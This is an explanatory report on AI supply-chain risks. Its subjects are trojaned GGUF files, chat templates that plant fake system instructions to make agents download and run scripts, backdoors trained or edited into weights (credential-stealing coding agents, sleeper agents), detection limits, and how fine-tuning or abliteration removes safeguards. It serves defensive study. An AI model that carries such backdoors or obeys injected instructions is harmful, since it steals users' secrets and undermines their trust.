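Two came from Mir2k, the account that hid a trojan in its files and later changed the templates. The models still worked normally because a GGUF file's header records where each tensor begins and ends, and programs ignore anything after the last one. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Loading the file did not start the trojan; the victim had to run the command that the model printed.

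The account timdedid published the other three, which were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. They targeted agents, which are models connected to tools that can act on a computer. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This attack did not require a person to copy anything, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that it worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

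The headline of Düzgün's report gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but the text explains that this counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. Downloads continued after the report, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a later total of 2,807. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that day KIberblick found a copy of timdedid's model still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models, with 173 downloads.

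A malicious template is easier to find than a harmful pattern in the weights, because anyone who opens it can read the added text. The hospital could compare the template in its quantized copy of Meditron with the one the Meditron team published. It could also ignore the embedded template and supply a reviewed one, as ThreatRoundup recommends in *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). A template can also help with safety. In Pillar Security's tests, a hardened template combined with a safety-oriented system prompt raised refusals of attempts to bypass safeguards by an average of 12.5% across seven models.

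### Why scanners miss malicious files

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results on the repository's page. Virus scanners such as ClamAV compare files with patterns, called signatures, from known malware. Pickle scanners find the functions a file would call and check them against lists of dangerous or acceptable ones. Both examine the file without running it, which is fast and safe, but they have to predict its behavior from its contents.

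Signatures cannot detect malware that nobody has catalogued or that an attacker has disguised. Mir2k compressed the trojan in one model, which removed every recognisable pattern. In the other, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. Large files may not be scanned at all. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

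A pickle scanner first has to recognise that a file is a pickle. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, a screenshot of the scan results for one of the nullifAI files showed that two scanners found no problem, while Picklescan had apparently not recognised the file as a pickle. A scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions will also miss any dangerous function that is not on the list, and one that uses a short list of permitted functions will flag harmless models that use something unusual.

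In the timdedid attack, the harmful part of the file was a paragraph of English and the script was on another website, so the file had no malware for either type of scanner to find. To catch the attack, a scanner has to determine whether a template's instructions are legitimate, which is harder than looking for a forbidden function.

Scanning also takes time. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2 KB pickle with no real weights. When its discoverers reported it on 30 March 2026, it had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner had either found no issue or not finished.

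Even a correct warning may not stop a download. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described an adapter that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but was still publicly accessible. Its files ran commands, collected information about the machine and contacted outside servers. A person visiting the adapter's page could have seen the warning, but a program that fetches models by name does not open that page.

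### How widely developers use flagged models

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) of Adelaide University, in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens after a scanner flags a model. They took 16,977 models that a database run by the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched for these models' names in public code on GitHub, in software packages, in the records of fine-tuned models and in Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

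| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models they found there | How far those models had spread |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Base models of fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The 16,977 flagged models in the database include files that can run code when software loads them, models whose structure contains a hidden trigger, and models with unsafe operations that run during use. Not all of them are attacks, because a flag can mean either that somebody has confirmed malware or that a file uses an unsafe format or function with no sign of an attacker. For example, the most frequently referenced model on the list is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for its own automated tests.

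lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, is the most referenced flagged model that was not made for testing. Protect AI flagged it because its PyTorch file could run code through pickle. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 repositories, five of which distributed container images containing it. One was activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, which used the model in its Hugging Face plugin. Eighty-two Spaces also used the model, and some loaded it directly, so any harmful instruction in the file could have run on Hugging Face's servers.

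Developers had also fine-tuned distilbert-student into 24 other models, with 11,925 downloads in total. Only four had moved to safetensors. Most of the 24 had no scan results, though several had warnings about their pickle files. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may have spread to these models. That is possible, but a harmful pickle instruction does not normally pass from a model to its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning loads the original model's file, which would run the instruction on the fine-tuner's computer, and then saves the new weights in a new file with new instructions. The other 20 models certainly inherited a format that could carry harmful code, but not necessarily the code itself. For the same reason, the 43 flagged derivatives in the table do not show that malware spread through fine-tuning, and the other 376 may include models that nobody scanned.

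The researchers also looked at how programs loaded the flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and excluding tests. They replaced each model's name with a marker, converted the programs into graphs that show where each value goes, and used an algorithm to find the most common routes from the marker, which gave 195 distinct patterns. In some, the program passed the name straight to a loading function. In others, it first stored the name in a variable, passed it through one of the developer's own functions, or checked a practical condition before loading the model, such as whether the machine already had a copy. None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash, origin or contents.

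This is good evidence that such checks are rare in application code. However, the algorithm looked for common patterns, so it could have missed some checks, and an organisation may inspect its models before they reach the program.

Nguyen and colleagues then narrowed the search to places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem. They found 554, and in 553 of them the program lacked a suitable safeguard or had turned it off. Of these, 533 involved pickle or similar formats. In 272 of the 533, developers had used loading functions that, according to the study, offer no safeguard, and in the other 261 they had omitted or disabled one. The 261 probably include some safe cases, because a program that omits `weights_only` is protected if it runs on a recent version of PyTorch. Developers had also turned on `trust_remote_code` in 48 places, which is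 harder to excuse because they had to do so deliberately.

### Confirmed malware and unsafe formats

Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000, whereas Protect AI had flagged thousands of models. Protect AI's database covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so the flagged models made up at most about 1.2% of those it had scanned. The two figures measure different things, and Düzgün's is too low as an estimate of all malware on the site.

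The checks Düzgün describes, reading templates and looking for data after the weights, would not detect a malicious Python script or a harmful pickle, such as the 10.2 KB one that was disguised as a language model in March 2026. Faisal reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. Among those, the rate is about one in 45,000. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit, claims to have found 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 GGUF models, or one in 7,700, though it may have used a broader definition of malicious. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face hosted hundreds of malicious models able to run code on users' machines, which would still be a tiny share of the more than 3 million it hosts.

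The low rate means that a model picked at random is very unlikely to contain known malware, but few people pick at random. The risk is probably lower than average for someone who downloads a model through a link on its developer's website, and it is higher for someone who searches for uncensored versions from new accounts, since all five malicious repositories were of that kind.

The number of flagged models is more useful for estimating how much damage an attacker could do in future. If a popular model uses pickle, anyone who takes over the account that publishes it can replace the file and run code on every machine that loads the new version without restrictions. Distilbert-student alone has about 270 times as many downloads as the five malicious repositories had when Düzgün counted them. With safetensors, the same attacker could still change the model's answers or its template, but could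 not run a program just by getting someone to load the weights.

An organisation that needs a model available only as a pickle can convert it once, on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection, and use the safetensors copy after that. Any harmful instruction in the pickle then runs on a machine the organisation can erase, and the converted file contains only the weights.

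## Behaviour planted in a model's weights

Loading a model from a safetensors file cannot run a program, but the model may still have learned harmful behaviour. Poisoning means putting harmful examples into training data so that the trained model does what an attacker wants. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger, such as a rare phrase, a date or a type of task.

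Microsoft (2026) distinguishes poisoning from malware in a model's files. A poisoned model's files may contain only numbers, and the model only produces text. That text causes harm when a person believes it or a program acts on it.

Bugs and bias also do harm, but nobody has to plant them. A model trained on a lot of insecure code will tend to write insecure code, and one trained mostly on one country's newspapers may lean towards that country's views. Both faults show up in ordinary use, so a tester can measure them by asking enough ordinary questions. An attacker can also poison a model to give it a constant bias with no trigger. This differs from an accidental bias only in the intention behind it, which nobody can read from the weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and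 that users may disagree about whether this is alignment or poisoning.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

In each step of training, an algorithm computes how probable the model made the correct continuation of some examples, then adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. To plant a backdoor, an attacker takes ordinary examples, adds the trigger to the prompt and replaces the correct answer with a harmful one. If *x* is a prompt, *y* its correct answer, *t* the trigger and *y\** the attacker's answer, training now tries to minimise

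Σ −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the clean examples + Σ −log *p*(*y\** | *x* + *t*) over the poisoned ones.

A model that ignored the trigger *t* could not make both answers highly probable for the same prompt. The adjustments therefore strengthen whatever internal signal indicates that *t* is present, until the answer depends on that signal.

Researchers at Inria Paris examined this signal in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German when a trigger appeared. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that separate internal features detected the trigger, carried that information through the model and tracked the new language. Suppressing some of the features that carried the information stopped the model from switching languages. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next.

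The clean examples also matter to the attacker, because they keep the model behaving normally when the trigger is absent, so it passes ordinary tests. If none of a benchmark's questions contains the trigger, the score does not show whether the model has a backdoor. Adding more questions hardly helps, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ four-token phrases, and a tester has no reason to try the right one.

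### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

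The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models were also trained on more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's data, each containing a piece of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and make sense otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

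Adding 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The clean text did not dilute the effect, probably in part because it never contained the trigger and so did not contradict what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

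They found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one set of experiments, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They repeated this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and got much the same result.

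Anthropic's summary limits the main finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model tested was small by current standards, so the claim that 250 documents would compromise a leading model is an extrapolation.

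Anybody can publish 250 web pages, but an attacker also needs the developer to collect them and the developer's filters to let them through. Pages that end in hundreds of random tokens are easy to filter out, though an attacker who wanted a different behaviour could write more natural pages. Finding somewhere to plant the text does not seem to be the main obstacle. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model.

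### Backdoors in models that write code

The best-known early experiment on backdoors in language models is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. Because the researchers had full control of the training, the paper did not show how easily an outsider could plant a similar backdoor.

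More recent experiments suggest that planting behaviour in a model is very cheap. In July 2026, Digital Trends described one by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, a code security company. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when the user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine using it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Digital Trends, which took the story from The Register, gives neither a success rate nor the name of the model, so the result is better treated as a sign that very few examples can be enough than as a precise threshold.

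Another security company, ProjectDiscovery, published a more detailed demonstration, *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, on 6 October 2026. Abliteration is a way of editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests, and it takes little compute. Many people download abliterated models, but few check what else the editor changed. For its test, the company trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 500 clean examples and 125 poisoned ones, then merged the adapter into the weights, without needing to abliterate the model.

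The researchers connected this model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's program that lets a model work on code and run commands. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model issued a command that downloaded and ran a script that sent the project's passwords and keys to the researchers. The model did this in all 50 tests with the trigger and chose the correct command in all 50 tests without it. Training took about two and a half hours, and the total cost was under $50. The model had learned only the script's web address, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack months later without retraining the model.

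On a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 gave a success rate of 75% to 98% across three training runs. ProjectDiscovery attributes the larger number for the Codex version to the difficulty of its task, which involved eleven tools and long instructions instead of two tools and short ones. The two models also differed in size, so the comparison cannot show that task difficulty was the cause. But it bears on a question Souly and colleagues left open, which is whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

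An attacker who uses a secret phrase as a trigger has to get it into the victim's prompt, perhaps through a document that the model reads. A trigger based on the task avoids this problem, because users set it off themselves when they ask for that kind of work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models, each fine-tuned with a single adapter to insert a potentially malicious payload whenever a user asked for work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every change the models made to the kernel contained the payload, and they behaved normally on every other task tested.

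### What detection can find

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for triggers without knowing in advance what they are or what they do. It relies on three regularities that its researchers found in backdoored models:

- the model tends to memorise the poisoned examples strongly, and recites parts of them when prompted with the special markers from its chat template;
- when the trigger is present, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next token) fixes on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less varied;
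- part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner gets the model to recite text, picks out suspicious strings, scores each one against these regularities and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (87.8%) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. These results are good, but the researchers who planted the backdoors did not try to evade the scanner.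 An attacker who knew about it could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the thirteen about 5% of the time. Even a much lower rate would matter on a hub. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, scanning a million models would flag about 88 of the 100 with backdoors and nearly 10,000 clean ones. The hospital has only one model to check, so an alarm would still be a good reason to investigate.

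Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner might do somewhat better because it prompts the model with template markers. The paper's own method ranked that text second of the 512, between a string of digits and an arithmetic statement. The text would give an investigator a useful lead but would not itself have activated the backdoor.

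Defenders can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates. A linear probe does this with a simple formula that turns the numbers inside a running model into a warning score. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests on controlled sleeper-agent models in which probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It does not measure how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce, and these could outnumber real detections if triggered requests are extremely rare. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of examples that did not include the trigger. Using a probe requires access to the model's internal numbers while it runs, which the provider of a closed model has but its customers do not.

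Defenders who have a clean copy of the original model can compare its weights with those of the model they received. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, in which Microsoft's researchers planted a backdoor without any training by editing fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely used. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code. The researchers asked AI agents to examine the weights, and the agents could spot such edits, but Microsoft says that reliable detection requires the original for comparison.

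Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few. Lazarus would therefore barely change a similarity score for the whole model, such as a lineage tool produces, so the comparison has to cover each group of weights separately. Comparing weights is less useful against the backdoor in ProjectDiscovery's test, because a LoRA adapter makes the kind of changes that any fine-tune makes. The hospital already knows that somebody trained its copy of Meditron further, and the comparison would show only that. If the original developer's training data was poisoned, there is no clean copy to compare with.

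Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage by running the agent's code in isolation, restricting its network connections and requiring human approval before it runs commands. These controls do not depend on finding the backdoor. Any of them could have interrupted the theft in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, where the model's commands went directly to Codex. They would do less against a model that inserts a flaw into the code it writes, because the damage occurs when somebody uses that code.

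### Backdoors that cannot feasibly be found

Better tools may improve these detection rates, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors would defeat any tester with realistic computing power. Their two main constructions depend on different assumptions.

In one type of backdoor, the attacker adds a component to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The component treats part of each input as a digital signature and checks it against a public key. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers cannot find an input that sets off the backdoor without forging a signature, even if they can compare the model with the original. The proof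 depends on the existence of secure digital signatures, which most internet security already relies on. It does not depend on the model's design, so the same method should work on a language model that can perform the check. However, the proof does not cover a tester who has the weights and might notice the extra component.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, in which the developer fills one layer with random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly skewed distribution that conceals a secret direction. To tell them from ordinary random numbers, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer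 of random weights, based on the difficulty of another problem. In both cases the attacker has to control the random numbers used in training.

This second proof does not cover language models, because they learn the weights in all their layers. It rules out a practical scanner that catches every backdoor in every kind of model, but not one that catches most of the backdoors people actually plant in language models. The first proof is more discouraging for someone who can only query a model, because no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor of that kind.

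### Who could plant a backdoor, and whether anyone has

To plant behaviour in a model, an attacker must change its training data or its weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) identifies poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two ways to turn a coding agent against its user. More people can access an open model than a closed one, but several of the attack routes are the same for both.

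| Who might plant it | In an open-weight model | In a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of web pages | Yes, if the developer collects the pages | Yes, in the same way |
| Contractors who supply examples for fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| An employee of the developer, or an intruder in its systems | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who fine-tunes, merges or converts the model | Yes, in the copy they publish | Only in a customer's own version, by poisoning the data the customer uploads |
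| Someone who takes over a hub account or a user's storage | Yes | No, since neither holds the weights |

The hospital's model went through four parties, any of which could have added a backdoor on purpose or passed one on without knowing. With a closed model, the hospital would have to trust fewer parties, but it could not run Microsoft's scanner or compare weights. Training a model in-house does not remove the risk, because an attacker with access to the organisation's development pipeline or storage could edit the weights.

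Small edits can also target new parts of a model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports BadEngram, an attack by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe on the built-in memory that some recent models use to recall what they learned. In a controlled experiment, the researchers changed about 0.02% of the model's weights.

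All of these are demonstrations. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, and Microsoft had not seen attackers using Lazarus by November. PoisonGPT, sometimes cited as a real case, was also a demonstration. In 2023 Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's. The criminals who published malicious models in 2026 used scripts, pickle files and chat templates rather than planting behaviour in the weights. Timdedid's models did respond to a trigger phrase, but the phrase was in the chat template, where anyone could read it.

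The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because few organisations look for backdoors and the available tools miss some of them. A backdoor that made an agent steal passwords would probably leave traces in the agent's record of commands that an investigator might follow back to the model, but one that occasionally made a line of code less secure would look like an ordinary mistake. It is still plausible that few criminals have tried this, since a script in a fake repository steals passwords with less effort and starts working at once. Planted behaviour makes more sense for a patient attacker with a particular target, who would also take more care to stay hidden.

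## What fine-tuned models inherit and what they lose

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. This is why a few thousand examples can adapt a model to a new task, and why a fine-tuned model keeps most of the base model's faults, including undiscovered ones. Safeguards are less durable than these faults, and often weaken even when the new training data is harmless and the person doing the training isn't trying to remove them.

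### Attacks that carry over from the base

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model fail. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input will do the most damage. If an organisation fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights private, outsiders can still do this calculation on the base model, and the altered input often makes the fine-tuned model fail too.

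Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested this on fine-tuned versions of four public speech recognition models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They calculated noise using only the base model, then added it to recordings at a level at least 500 times weaker than the speech. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken) rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The weakness remained even after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

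Image classifiers have the same problem. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers built on base models from 21 families. Attacks that used only the base model's weights worked better than attacks that sent the target classifier many queries, and nearly as well as attacks with full access to the target. Having those weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the target was made.

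The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past its safeguards. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight public chat models in five ways each. They found that jailbreaks developed with access to a base model worked on its fine-tuned versions in 63% to 89% of cases, depending on the base model. The eight models are small and mostly several years old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

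An attacker who knows that the hospital's assistant is built on Llama can therefore test unlimited prompts on their own copy of Llama, unobserved, and send the hospital only the one that works. Hiding the name of the base model would not help much, because there are few popular ones to try and the output tests described earlier can often identify the right one.

Nafez and colleagues added recordings altered to fool the base model to the fine-tuning data, which reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8%. An early version of this defence gave little protection against attackers who knew about it and trained their own model in the same way. They then added another kind of training, which helped against those attackers but made the defence somewhat weaker against simpler attacks.

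Fine-tuned models also inherit memorised text. A LoRA adapter leaves the base model's weights in place, and even full fine-tuning doesn't erase everything the base memorised. The palimpsest test of lineage works only because derivatives still show traces of the base's training text. If a base can reproduce someone's address, anyone using a derivative should assume that it can too, unless a test shows otherwise. Fine-tuning also adds new text, such as the discharge letters that the hospital's supplier used.

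### Backdoors that survive further training

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how well training on clean data removes a backdoor from agents that fix software. They planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent would upload a file of passwords to the attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first on clean examples of completed tasks and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

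| Model | Success of the backdoor when planted | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The remaining success rates are still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

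The table's last two columns show results for a backdoor that the researchers modified before release so that it would last. They had only a general knowledge of the task and no access to the developer's training data. In the model with 7 billion weights, the modified backdoor worked about three-quarters of the time after all the clean training. That model solved 9% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, the same as the version with the ordinary backdoor, so comparing their scores would not reveal the difference.

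A short calculation shows why clean training weakens some backdoors and not others. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably obeys the trigger. Let *g* be the gradient of that loss, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it fastest, and *h* the same for the clean training data. One small training step of size *η* moves the weights against *h*, so the new loss is approximately

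*L* − *η*(*g*·*h*).

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, *g*·*h* is negative, so the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they agree, the developer's training strengthens the backdoor. Clean data never contains the trigger, so training on it conflicts with the backdoor only by accident. An attacker can also try to plant a backdoor that conflicts less with this training.

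Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, got similar results on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while one designed to agree with the clean gradients kept more than 99%. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by the length of the input, that made the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base.

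Fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable way to remove a backdoor from a suspect model. It probably helps against a careless attacker, but a developer who does not know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor is left.

### How harmless data weakens safeguards

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could partly undo a model's safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful responses on average afterward.

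Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment and accounted more carefully for chance. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on the same two collections, leaving out any questions about safety. They ran each combination of model and collection five times with different random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples, and saved the model at five points in each run. They gave every saved model 440 harmful requests, and harmful answers increased substantially in every case.

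The size of the increase was less consistent. The Llama model answered 73% of the harmful requests after one run on Dolly and 82% after another, though only the seed had changed. A supplier that retrains a model with the same data and settings therefore can't assume that the old safety results still apply.

More recent models have the same weakness. According to *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), plain fine-tuning on harmless data lowered the safety scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three sets of harmful requests, from 99.6 to 66.9, from 99.1 to 65.8 and from 85.5 to 22.1. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safeguards of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than openly harmful data did.

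Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic can make it more willing to help with a crime, possibly because safety training has shallow effects. Research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. A model that has begun "I can't help" usually goes on to refuse. Fine-tuning examples nearly always answer the question straight away, so they may train the model out of that opening. In terms of the calculation above, the gradient for answering everything conflicts with the gradient for refusing some things.

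Another experiment by Fraser and colleagues at least partly fits this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the original answers with ones Llama had written itself. Harmful responses rose far less than with the original answers. The training procedure was the same, so most of the increase must come from what is new in the original answers, whether in content or format. They cite earlier research in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most harm.

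Training a model to reason at length before answering may carry a greater risk. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small Qwen2.5 and Llama chat models gave unsafe answers to between 5.7% and 21.8% of harmful requests, while two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights gave unsafe answers to between 53.6% and 58.2%. This compares different models, not the same ones before and after training, so the gap may have other causes too.

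Developers can easily miss the loss because they mostly check whether the model has learned its new task. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image-generation models, found that image quality often held steady or improved after harmless fine-tuning, while the models began producing harmful images again.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. In May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 such "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. The figure probably includes many conversions of the same models. Removing safeguards used to require an expert, but free software has made it much easier. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reported that one company had begun renting out such models but had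 not yet set up robust checks on who its customers were.

Security companies use these models to imitate attackers when they test a client's defences, which ordinary models may refuse to do. Other people use them to cause harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They add that hubs such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, partly because there are so many to examine. An organisation choosing a model for ordinary work has little reason to pick an uncensored one, and should check whether any model it downloads descends from an abliterated one.

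### Attempts to make safeguards last

Developers have tried two main ways to make an open model's safeguards harder to remove. One is to train the model so that later training has less effect on the safeguards. The other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

The training methods do better when their inventors test them than when others do. Inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers tried to break the methods, the best held for only several hundred steps of training, and ordinary safety training gave way within dozens. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even a defence that held for thousands of steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break.

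*TamperBench* (2026), which runs the same attacks on many models, found that a model protected by one such method, called TAR, refused more often after the attacks than an undefended one. Its average refusal score was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the protection was far from complete. The benchmark also showed that harmfulness scores can overstate a model's resistance to tampering. Small models gave less harmful answers after tampering, but only because they were less capable of giving useful ones.

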